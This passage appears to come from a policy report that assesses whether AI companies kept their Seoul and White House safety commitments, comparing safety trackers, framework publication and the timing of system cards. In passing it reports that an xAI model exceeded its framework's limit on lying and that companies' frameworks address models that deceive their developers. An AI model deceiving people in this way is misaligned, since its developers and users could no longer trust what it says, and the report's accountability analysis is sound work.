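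SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, also drew on system cards and research papers. Stelling and colleagues dropped these because a framework is a continuing commitment, while a research paper may describe something the company did only once. They also wanted to avoid favouring large companies that publish a great deal. As a result, their scores measure policy and not practice, so they cannot detect decoupling. A careful company with a brief framework scores badly, while a company with a detailed framework scores well even if it ignores it. Stelling and colleagues themselves mention that xAI released a model without the card its framework had led people to expect.

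The scores also apply only to particular versions of the frameworks. SaferAI assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. SaferAI disclosed a possible conflict of interest because it had helped write G42's framework, which came third.

### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies much more broadly. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing.

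The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, safety benchmarks and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey about matters companies rarely make public, such as whistleblower protections and outside testing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F, each covering only the areas that matched their expertise. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators within an area. The institute converted the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged the experts' grades for each area. It then averaged the six areas for the overall score, so information sharing, with ten indicators, counts the same as safety frameworks, with four.

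| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | F |
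| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

The numerical scores are more informative than the letter grades. A C+ begins at 2.3, and OpenAI scored 2.28, which the index lists as a C in its table of grades but as a C+ in its text. OpenAI received a C+ in the previous edition, in winter 2025, so whether its grade fell depends on a difference of 0.02 points. Google DeepMind has the same letter grade as OpenAI but scored 0.27 points lower.

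Changes in grades between editions are also hard to interpret. The institute kept 35 indicators and added two, on companies' responses to serious incidents and on military uses of AI. A company could therefore receive a lower grade for conduct that earlier reviewers had not been asked to consider. xAI fell from a D to an F, but this was also the first time it had declined to answer the survey, so its reviewers had less information than before.

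Only one of the 37 indicators directly concerns the Seoul commitments. Many of the others concern things a company may never have promised to do. One indicator is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. A company that considers such a ban mistaken can lose marks without breaking a promise. The index is better read as the reviewers' judgement of how responsibly a company behaves than as a measure of whether it keeps its promises.

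### Four other trackers

The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, runs two trackers. Its Seoul Tracker grades the original 16 signatories on the policies they promised to publish by February 2025. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) reported that ten of them had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

The Midas Project's other tracker, the Watchtower, records changes to safety policies and alleged violations of them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several of its cases and groups them by whether the company evaded, ignored or changed its rules. The project's staff also question companies, and the answers can add to the published record. Google first told them that its existing tests covered an updated model, and said it had run further tests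 only when they asked again.

METR keeps an archive of published frameworks, arranged by version and date, but does not grade them. It states that listing a policy does not mean endorsing it. Anyone checking a company's conduct can use the archive to see which rules were in force when the company released a particular model.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who worries that future AI could cause human extinction, created AI Lab Watch to track what companies do to prevent extreme risks. In July 2025, AI Lab Watch (2025) gave Anthropic 27%, Google DeepMind 21%, OpenAI 17%, Meta 5%, xAI and Microsoft 3% each, and DeepSeek 1%. The scores combine seven categories, and risk assessment has the largest weight, at 27% of the total. Stein-Perlman also keeps a list of companies' commitments, but AI Lab Watch does not use it in the scores.

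| Tracker | What it assesses | Main evidence | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Whether companies documented what they promised the White House | Companies' own publications | Percentage from 30 yes-or-no indicators |
| Stelling and colleagues | How complete and firm a framework is | The framework alone | Percentage from 65 weighted criteria |
| Future of Life Institute | Responsible conduct in general | Publications, benchmarks, news reports and a survey | Letter grades from seven reviewers |
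| The Midas Project's Seoul Tracker | Whether signatories published the promised policy, and how good it is | Published policies, and conduct where evidence exists | Letter grade |
| The Watchtower | Policy changes and alleged violations | Policies, system cards and companies' answers | Written account of each case |
| METR's archive | Nothing; it preserves the texts | Published policies | Dated list of versions |
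| AI Lab Watch | Actions that would reduce extreme risks | Public information | Percentage from seven weighted categories |

The trackers can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they assess different things. SaferAI placed Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch placed Google DeepMind far ahead. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework contained more explicit commitments, such as detailed plans for monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relied more on discretionary wording. AI Lab Watch, however, gave credit for safety research, on which Google DeepMind scored 56% and Meta 28%.

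Stein-Perlman writes that he endorses "the words more than the numbers". When he announced the redesigned site in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, one reader asked what a score of 37% meant. The percentages have no natural unit, so the question has no good answer, but readers can still use them to compare companies. If all seven categories counted equally, no company's score would change by more than about two points, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would remain first, second and third. The choice of weights therefore matters little here compared with the choice of categories and the judgements within them.

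### How far to trust the scores

All these trackers depend heavily on what companies choose to publish, and most treat silence as failure. This makes the low scores for protecting model weights hard to interpret, because a company may have excellent security and keep quiet about it to avoid helping thieves. Only one of the eight White House commitments required companies to report anything to the public, so a company that said nothing about its security had not necessarily broken a promise. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company had published evidence on each of the three indicators, which suggests that the others could disclose more without endangering themselves. A zero in their scoring means that an outsider cannot tell whether the company kept its promise.

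Silence is more damaging under the Seoul commitments, which include a promise of transparency, although a company could still appeal to the exceptions.

Scores can also be too generous, because trackers usually rely on what companies say about themselves. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently check official reports and has to assume they are truthful. Wang and colleagues gave points for steps towards a goal even if the company was working against that goal elsewhere. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Compliance reviews are meant to check such claims properly, which requires access to the company's internal records.

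When a promise is vague, scorers have to supply the standard themselves. One sentence of the White House commitments covers empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. Wang and colleagues split it into four indicators. Twelve of the 16 companies earned the point for safety research and eleven the point for protecting children. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering trust and safety teams, which required a company to show that it had such a team and had given it adequate resources or authority. More companies would have passed a looser test, and the wording of the commitment gives no reason to prefer either test.

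The reviewers' opinions may also bias the scores. As Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out, the Future of Life Institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risks, and its panel includes prominent researchers who share that concern, such as Stuart Russell and David Krueger. People who think the danger is extreme will probably grade the same evidence more harshly, especially for existential safety, where six of the nine companies received an F. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed.

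This kind of bias should affect the general level of the grades more than the order of the companies. Wang and colleagues' study gives the order some support, since it also ranked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the top three, though with OpenAI first. AI Lab Watch had the same top three, but this is weaker evidence because the institute uses AI Lab Watch's record of safety research as part of its own evidence. The institute also borrows indicators and evidence from SaferAI. Because every tracker relies on disclosure, the agreement may partly show that these three companies publish more than the rest.

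Mistral, which came last in the index, objects that the method penalises developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It told Axios that its customers decide how to adapt and deploy its models and can build in the safety controls they need. It also argued that it is dangerous for a handful of companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone, and that open models are a check on this because outsiders can examine them.

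The objection is partly right. One indicator measures whether a developer stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, and a company that releases its weights can hardly do that. But the indicator also reflects a real difference in risk, since customers who are free to add controls can also remove them. Openness can't explain most of Mistral's result, because the index also scores companies on whether they have a safety framework, clear lines of responsibility and protection for whistleblowers, all of which are compatible with releasing weights. Mistral had promised at Seoul to publish a framework.

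Companies may also learn to raise their scores without improving safety. Wang and colleagues defend their reliance on company documents partly by arguing that it lets companies control their own scores. That is fair to the companies, but it means that better communications can raise a score as effectively as better safety work. SaferAI publishes suggestions for improvement on every criterion for every company. A developer could follow them, copy the strongest passages from its competitors and reach 54% without running any more tests. Stelling and colleagues recognise the risk that public grades will encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation, which would be ceremonial adoption.

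The Future of Life Institute counts completing its survey as one of the 37 indicators. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and that the growing number of replies "shows that they care". That may be true, but answering a questionnaire takes little effort, and only the companies' later conduct could show whether the kind of recoupling Tilcsik described had followed.

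A tracker that records violations creates the opposite temptation, which is to promise little. The Watchtower can record a violation only if the company's promise was clear enough to break. SaferAI's method counteracts this by giving vague frameworks low marks. To do well on both, a company would have to make firm promises and either keep them or break them undetected. To tell whether a rising score reflects a real change, a tracker would have to look for a sacrifice that came with it, such as a delayed release or the decision to publish an unfavourable test result.

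## Which signatories published a framework, and when

By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories had published a framework. Two of the other eight, Mistral and Zhipu, still had not published one in June 2026, almost 16 months after the Paris deadline.

The table combines METR's March and December 2025 lists with the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, which uses evidence up to 3 June. The index covers only seven of the signatories.

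| Company | Signed | First framework | Paris deadline, February 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2024 | September 2023 | Published | Published | Published |
| OpenAI | May 2024 | December 2023 | Published | Published | Published |
| Google | May 2024 | May 2024 | Published | Published | Published |
| Naver | May 2024 | 2024 | Published | Published | Not covered |
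| Amazon | May 2024 | February 2025 | Published | Published | Not covered |
| Cohere | May 2024 | February 2025 | Published | Published | Not covered |
| G42 | May 2024 | February 2025 | Published | Published | Not covered |
| Meta | May 2024 | February 2025 | Published | Published | Published |
| Microsoft | May 2024 | February 2025 | Published | Published | Not covered |
| xAI | May 2024 | Draft February 2025, full version August 2025 | Draft only | Published | Published |
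| IBM | May 2024 | None | Different document | Different document | Not covered |
| Samsung Electronics | May 2024 | None | Different document | Different document | Not covered |
| Inflection AI | May 2024 | None | Not published | Not published | Not covered |
| Mistral AI | May 2024 | None | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Technology Innovation Institute | May 2024 | None | Not published | Not published | Not covered |
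| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | May 2024 | None | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Magic | February 2025 | 2024 | Published | Published | Not covered |
| Nvidia | February 2025 | By March 2025 | Unclear | Published | Not covered |
| MiniMax | February 2025 | None | Not published | Not published | Not covered |
| 01.AI | February 2025 | None | Not published | Not published | Not covered |

Two of the dates are approximate. METR's list seems to run in order of publication, which would put Magic's policy in 2024, before Magic signed. METR had found Nvidia's framework by March 2025, but Nvidia may have published it shortly before or after the deadline.

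### The effect of the deadline

The pledge did not prompt all twelve frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already released detailed policies when the sixteen companies made their commitments, according to METR, and Magic probably had one before it joined. Of the 13 original signatories that still had to write a framework, seven (54%) did and six did not. That 54% is a better measure of what the pledge achieved than the overall total, although some of the seven might have published a framework anyway.

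Six of those seven published in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit. METR counted twelve frameworks in March 2025 and the same twelve in December. In November, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also put the number at "at least 12", with over half announced that year. None of the companies that had missed the deadline published a framework in the following ten months.

This pattern fits the prediction that companies keep promises when a breach would be visible. A missing document was easy to notice when the date was fixed and governments were gathering in Paris, but no official occasion drew attention to it afterwards. However, the dates alone can't rule out another explanation, that every company that meant to publish did so on time and the rest never intended to.

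Two of the four late signatories had a framework by December 2025, compared with ten of the first 16. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's argument about treaties suggests that late joiners would do worse, but four companies are too few to test it.

A published framework may also not be fully in operation. The Future of Life Institute reported in 2026 that Anthropic and Meta had implemented most of their policies and safeguards, basing its assessment of Anthropic on the company's own survey response. It listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still implementing theirs. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had first published frameworks at least two years earlier, but both had since revised them, so some of the unfinished work may concern newer provisions.

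### What counts as a framework

IBM and Samsung each published a paper in response to the Seoul commitments. In March 2025, METR called these "similar documents" but left them out of its count of twelve frameworks. According to METR's later list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without producing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework concerned AI that runs on devices such as phones.

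In the Seoul text, signatories promised a framework "focused on severe risks", so a strict rule excludes both companies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports the same total, with eight of the 20 signatories having failed to honour the commitment. A lenient rule accepts any safety document that a company published in response to the pledge. The strict rule seems closer to what the companies promised, because a company could satisfy the lenient one by describing whatever it already did.

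However, METR's list does not make it very clear what counts as a framework. It includes Cohere, whose framework sets no capability thresholds and deals with risks to its business customers, such as malware, insecure code and outputs that lead to illegal discrimination. Excluding IBM because its document neglects severe risks would therefore require a reason for including Cohere.

A stricter rule would count a document, whatever its title, only if it contains the thresholds and the conditions for halting deployment and development that the Seoul text requires. In METR's December comparison, the frameworks of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia lack capability thresholds. Amazon's and xAI's have thresholds but no conditions for halting development, and Magic's has no conditions for halting deployment. The other six frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft, contain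 all three elements.

| Rule, applied to December 2025 | All 20 signatories | First 16 signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient: any safety document published in response | 14 (70%) | 12 (75%) |
| Strict: a framework on METR's list | 12 (60%) | 10 (63%) |
| Strict, with capability thresholds | 9 (45%) | 8 (50%) |
| Strict, with thresholds and conditions for halting both deployment and development | 6 (30%) | 6 (38%) |

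The dispute over IBM and Samsung changes the count by only two companies, while requiring frameworks to include the main contents of the promise cuts the strict count in half. Even the last row is generous, because METR recorded only whether each element was present, not whether its wording was as vague as Stelling and colleagues often found.

### Why the Midas Project found more failures

The Midas Project's Seoul Tracker found that ten of the original 16 companies had failed at least one component of the promise. By METR's count of documents, ten of the same 16 had published a framework by March. The two groups overlap because a company could publish a framework and still leave out part of what it had promised. Meta and xAI published frameworks, but The Midas Project named both among the failures. It also named Mistral, which had published nothing.

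The ITU reports that, according to the tracker, six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. These totals would match METR's list if the first two groups were the ten companies with frameworks and the third group were the six without. This grouping is inferred from the totals, and the two organisations may have treated IBM and Samsung differently.

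The six companies that satisfied The Midas Project differ from the six in the bottom row of the table above. Meta's framework contains all the elements that METR looked for, but Meta failed at least one component on The Midas Project's tracker. A framework can contain a heading or a threshold even if the provision under it does not do what the company promised.

Six companies had fulfilled every component, but none of them earned better than a B-, because the letter grades also reflect quality. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft, but it credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing specific dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers.

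A grade of this kind gives more information than a count of documents but is easier to dispute. A company might reasonably argue that its thresholds deserve a C rather than a D, but it can't argue that it has published a framework when it has not.

### xAI's late framework

On 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened, xAI (2025) published a draft framework and said it planned to release an updated version within three months. The draft applied only to "future models not currently in development", so it excluded the models xAI had already released and those it was building.

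The draft also left its thresholds blank. In a copy dated 20 February, xAI (2025) listed six tests of dangerous knowledge and skills, each with a limit of "X%" and an example of what X might be. xAI had not adopted any limits, and said it would choose the tests and set the limits for malicious use in a later version. The example for a test of practical virology was 15%. That would have been a strict limit, because xAI wrote that its safeguards would be adequate only if its model's results stayed within the thresholds. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on that test, and the best language models of January 2025 scored 35.4%.

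That version was due by 10 May 2025, counting from the first draft. xAI published its *Risk Management Framework* on 20 August. Gallagher describes this as six months late, which is right counting from the Paris deadline, but it was a little over three months after the date xAI had set for itself.

The August framework set thresholds and applied to xAI's existing models. xAI (2025) required a system to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry before it could be deployed, on a test developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The framework also limited how often a model could lie, and a model released a week later exceeded that limit. The framework kept the virology test as a way of measuring models but set no limit for it. xAI said it planned to add thresholds based on other tests.

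The Future of Life Institute acknowledged in December 2025 that xAI had formalised its framework, but criticised the framework for covering a narrow range of risks and not specifying how breaching a threshold would lead to safeguards. At the end of that month, xAI replaced the framework with one that it said complied with California's new law on frontier AI (xAI, 2025). Another version took effect on 30 June 2026.

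METR included the February draft in its March count and marked it as a draft. That is defensible for an archive, but the draft is hard to count as keeping the Seoul promise because it set no thresholds and covered no model that existed or was under development. Without it, nine of the original 16 companies (56%) had a framework by the deadline.

To its credit, xAI labelled the document a draft and gave a date for the next version. If it had presented the same material as a finished policy, nobody could have said that xAI was late.

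### Companies that have fallen behind the frontier

In March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit, Microsoft hired two of Inflection AI's founders and most of its staff, and Inflection turned towards selling AI to businesses. If Inflection no longer builds frontier models, it may have nothing for a framework to cover.

The promise to publish had a fixed date and no stated exception for companies that fell behind, though Inflection can argue that it was meant to show that companies were developing and deploying their frontier models responsibly. Inflection also signed after its staff had left, so it almost certainly knew its position at the time. Removing it from the count would raise the strict publication rate only slightly, from 60% to 63% of all signatories and from 63% to 67% of the first group.

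A company behind the frontier can still easily publish a framework. Magic promised to develop detailed tests for dangerous capabilities before deploying frontier coding models, which let it state its policy before it had to apply it. METR has written a sample framework for developers that have not reached the frontier. A signatory that believes the commitments no longer apply could at least say so publicly, in a page or two, and explain what would make them apply again. Outsiders could then tell whether the company had changed its business or ignored its promise.

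Mistral has a weaker excuse than Inflection. On 6 October 2026, it released a preview of Mistral Large 4, its largest model so far, with a trillion parameters. Mistral advertises the model's "frontier performance" and describes it as competitive with the best open models. Mistral could argue that leading open models still trail the most advanced closed ones and so fall outside the Seoul definition. That argument would be hard to reconcile with its advertising, and it would not explain why Mistral had not published a framework by February 2025.

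Zhipu, now operating as Z.ai, also continues to build large models. The Future of Life Institute found that it had no published framework and relied on government guidance for the most extreme risks. However, Z.ai had some arrangements for responding to incidents and was more open than the other Chinese companies in the index. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, was the only chief executive of the nine companies to have signed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence.

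## Whether releases came with the promised test results

In 2025, OpenAI, Google and xAI each released an important model before publishing the results of its dangerous-capability evaluations. OpenAI published them 23 days after releasing Deep Research, Google 34 days after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI 42 days after releasing Grok 4. OpenAI decided not to publish a safety report for another model, GPT-4.1, but it released several other models that year with a system card on the same day.

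### How to audit a release

A release should be checked against the promises that applied on its launch day. The Seoul commitments require companies to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to report its capabilities and limitations publicly, but they set no deadline for the report. According to Fortune (2025), the White House commitments required a report on every major public release more powerful than the state of the art at the time. OpenAI and Google signed both sets of commitments, but xAI signed only the Seoul commitments. A company's own framework may also specify when it must retest a model.

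The next step is to date the launch, ideally from the first day members of the public could use the model, even if the company called it a "preview" or offered it only to some subscribers. Companies dispute this choice, but people can misuse a model as soon as they have access to it.

A system card's date can be harder to establish, because companies edit their cards. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), for example, went through at least three versions between 16 April and 9 May. OpenAI's online card for Deep Research is dated 25 February 2025, but one of its tables lists risk categories that OpenAI seems to have adopted only in April. Archived copies are therefore safer evidence than the current page.

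Finally, the auditor lists the dangers the company tested for, the version of the model it tested, the scores, and how those scores relate to the company's thresholds. The audit can then reach any of four adverse findings.

| Finding | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Not tested | An admission by the company, or evidence from inside it |
| Tested but not disclosed | A credible statement that the tests took place, but no published results |
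| Disclosed late | Results published after the public launch |
| Disclosed too thinly to check | A card that lacks the tests, scores or explanations needed to judge its conclusions |

A missing card alone can't separate the first two findings, and more than one finding can apply to the same release.

| Release | Public launch | First card | Delay | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days | Disclosed late |
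| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 27 February 2025 | None | On time |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days; 34 for detailed results | Disclosed late, and at first too thinly |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | Not applicable | Not disclosed; unclear whether tested |
| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | None | On time |
| xAI Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days | Disclosed late, with gaps |
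| OpenAI ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 | None | On time |
| Google Gemini 3 Deep Think upgrade | 12 February 2026 | None at launch | 7 days until a card for a related model | Tested, according to Google, but not disclosed at launch |

### Releases with a card on the first day

OpenAI published its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) on 17 July 2025, the same day it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse websites, run code and create documents for its user. Eight days earlier, xAI had released Grok 4 without a system card.

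OpenAI (2025) released GPT-4.5 as a "research preview" in February and still published its system card the same day. The company reported that it had carried out extensive safety evaluations before deployment and had found no significant increase in risk over existing models.

For these releases, the developers reported test results when they had promised to. This shows that a developer can finish a card in time for a competitive launch, though the tests it describes may still be poor.

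### Deep Research and the first 23 days

Deep Research searches the internet and writes long reports on what it finds. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) announced the tool's launch for Pro subscribers on 2 February 2025. The next day, OpenAI added a note to the announcement saying that it had tested the underlying model, rated it "medium" risk and would publish a system card when Plus subscribers got access.

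OpenAI published the Deep Research system card on 25 February, the day it opened the tool to Plus subscribers, as it had promised. According to the dates on OpenAI's pages, the card came 23 days after the tool's first release, although TIME counted 22. OpenAI told TIME that it had done "rigorous safety testing".

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) contained information that outsiders could have used earlier. It reported the first medium rating for cybersecurity that OpenAI had given a model. It also said that several biology tests put OpenAI's models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. A model that could give such help would have been rated "high", and the framework of the time prohibited OpenAI from deploying a model that was still at high risk after safeguards. The note of 3 February had given the overall rating but neither of these details.

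The card was also fairly thorough, covering hacking, biological and chemical weapons, nuclear and radiological weapons, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI tested both the released version and one without the final safety training. It also considered whether the model had found answers to the hacking tests online, which would have inflated its scores. The model stayed below the high threshold for cybersecurity even when OpenAI counted those attempts.

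OpenAI had a reasonable argument for starting with a small group, because it used the time before expanding access to test further. But that does not explain why it did not publish at least a summary of the results it already had.

### GPT-4.1 and the meaning of "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025 and added it to ChatGPT a month later, according to Wikipedia's *GPT-4.1*. OpenAI told reporters that it would not publish a safety report because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

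This argument is somewhat persuasive, because if a company tests a stronger model and finds it acceptable, a weaker model is probably acceptable too. But o3 and o4-mini came out two days after GPT-4.1, so outsiders could not consult their test results when GPT-4.1 launched. OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, the earlier model whose published tests might otherwise have covered it.

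In CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, an OpenAI spokesperson gave a second reason, pointing to the company's new framework, which focuses on releases with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" that existing safeguards do not address. However, OpenAI published that framework in the same week as GPT-4.1. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI described the launch of those models as the first under the new version, which implies that GPT-4.1 came out under the old one. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, thought the company had abandoned an earlier commitment to test fine-tuned models, meaning existing models adapted with further training. He preferred that OpenAI withdraw a commitment openly rather than ignore it, but wanted the company to be clearer about what it had done.

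The spokesperson also cited a 2023 post in which OpenAI limited its promises to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". If "current" means 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model, GPT-4.1 probably qualifies. If it means the day of release, a company can exempt any model even slightly weaker than the best one available.

SplxAI, an outside security company, ran more than 1,000 simulated conversations with a financial-advice chatbot and found GPT-4.1 three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow intentional misuse. The comparison reused instructions written for GPT-4o, and SplxAI got better results after spending four to five hours on new ones. In May, OpenAI published some safety scores for GPT-4.1, including, according to VentureBeat, 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of how well a model resists attempts to bypass its safeguards, and 0.96 on such attempts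 written by people. Neither SplxAI's test nor these scores measured whether the model could help someone make a weapon, so it remains unclear whether OpenAI ran dangerous-capability evaluations on GPT-4.1.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the parliamentarians' letter

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model on 25 March 2025 and within days made it available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, who led the product, said that Google used experimental releases to collect feedback in a limited way. She said that Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card when the model went into full production.

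Google published the first model card on 16 April, 22 days after the launch. It had only a brief section on safety tests, and Google promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities "soon". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American think tank, called the documentation "meager". He suspected that Google either had not finished its tests or had decided to withhold the results until the full release. Google replied that it was "inaccurate" to suggest it had broken its commitments.

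On 28 April, after 34 days, Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that included results. The results mattered because Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an alert threshold, which Google sets well below the "critical capability levels" in its framework. In the version of the card dated 9 May, Google reported that this was the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks and that the model had not reached the critical level. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up work on safeguards.

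Google also wrote that tests of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. This reasoning assumes that capabilities do not increase too much between rounds of testing. The later results were consistent with this reasoning, but users had the model for over a month before anyone outside Google could check.

In an open letter dated 29 August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI UK published the letter, and the former defence secretary Des Browne was among those who signed it. The signatories argued that calling a public model "experimental" did not release Google from its obligations, and asked the company to set a timetable for future reports. A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company was fulfilling its public commitments and that its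 models underwent rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute (the government body that tests advanced models) and other outside testers.

PauseAI's background paper, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, made two charges. The weaker one is that Google violated the "spirit" of its promise to assess risks before deployment, because the first model card came so late. The promise concerns when a company assesses a model rather than when it publishes the results, and Google said that it had run tests before the launch.

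The other charge was that Google had broken its promise to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks. In April, Google did not answer Fortune's direct questions about the AI Security Institute. The updated card mentioned outside testers without naming them. Google named three of them (Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis) only in August, 157 days after the launch, in reply to TIME. It also confirmed then that it had given the institute the model only after the release. The Seoul text sets no deadline for such an explanation, so Google could argue that it eventually complied, but it could have kept the promise with a single sentence in April.

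### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, according to Microsoft, which offers the model to its cloud customers. Eight days later, Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported that there was still no system card and that xAI had not replied to questions about whether one existed.

Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, denied that the company had done no testing. He wrote that it had run dangerous-capability evaluations on the model, but he gave no results. Benzinga instead reported that Hendrycks had confirmed xAI ran no such evaluations, but added in the same sentence that the company had not published the results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, asked which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly. Marks worked for a competitor, but nobody outside xAI could answer his questions.

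xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the date 20 August, 42 days after the launch and the same day as the company's first complete framework. Nine days later, TIME still reported that xAI had published nothing, so either the reporter missed the card or xAI put it online after the date printed on it.

The results suggest that the delay mattered. Grok 4 scored between 60% and 71%, depending on the version, on the virology test that xAI had named in its draft framework. That is about three times the average for human experts. It scored 44% to 47% on finding errors in laboratory instructions, against 38.4% for experts. xAI called biology the area of highest concern and added filters to block requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. The model also solved 43% of 40 hacking exercises without guidance. xAI said outside testers had found the model less capable at hacking than a human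 professional, but did not name the testers.

xAI did not evaluate radiological or nuclear capabilities. It argued that governments restrict the relevant information and closely monitor the materials. The argument is plausible, but OpenAI had tested Deep Research on both dangers with unclassified questions despite making a similar point about materials. This is one of the few clear cases of "not tested" at any of the three companies, and it is clear because xAI disclosed it.

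The card also covers the versions of Grok 4 that were "now available" in August. xAI relied heavily on the model's standing instructions as a safeguard, and it had changed them in July after Grok searched for Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own and picked up an internet joke in which it called itself "MechaHitler". The card therefore gives little evidence about how well xAI had protected the model at launch.

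### The upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think

On 12 February 2026, Google released an upgrade to Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for difficult problems. The upgraded mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of symbolic reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

The Midas Project had to ask Google twice about this upgraded version of Deep Think. According to Gallagher, Google's spokesperson based the first answer on Deep Think running on the older Gemini 3 Pro, then said in the second that further evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the upgraded Deep Think had been running on this new model all along.

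That inference is reasonable but unproven, and the account comes from an organisation that campaigns on such lapses. The comparison with Gemini 3 Pro may also exaggerate the improvement, because a mode designed for hard problems should beat the standard model. The previous version of Deep Think would be a fairer comparison.

Even if the underlying model had not changed, the existing evaluations might not have been enough, because the upgrade evidently got more capability out of the model. Google had also published a separate card for an earlier version, the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, so there was precedent for documenting the mode separately. By Google's own account, it tested the upgrade but did not disclose the results at launch.

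### What counts as a new model

Most of these disputes concern whether an obligation applied. Google told Kahn and Nolan that it would publish a full safety report "once per model family". Bankston worried that this would leave out fine-tuned versions, which can behave very differently from the model they are based on. But fully testing every small update would be expensive and might add little.

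Google's May 2025 update to Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how a company can release a new version without repeating every test. The new version was better at writing code but about the same or slightly worse on many other benchmarks. Google repeated some of its cybersecurity tests, where the previous version had reached the alert threshold, and marked biological and other weapons, AI research and deceptive behaviour as "N/A". The new version solved 22 of 48 hacking challenges, compared with 21 for the old one. Because Google published both sets of results and identified what it had not repeated, readers can judge whether the decision was sensible. OpenAI did something similar for GPT-5.1, publishing an addendum to an existing card that gave updated "baseline safety metrics" and referred back to its earlier work on GPT-5.

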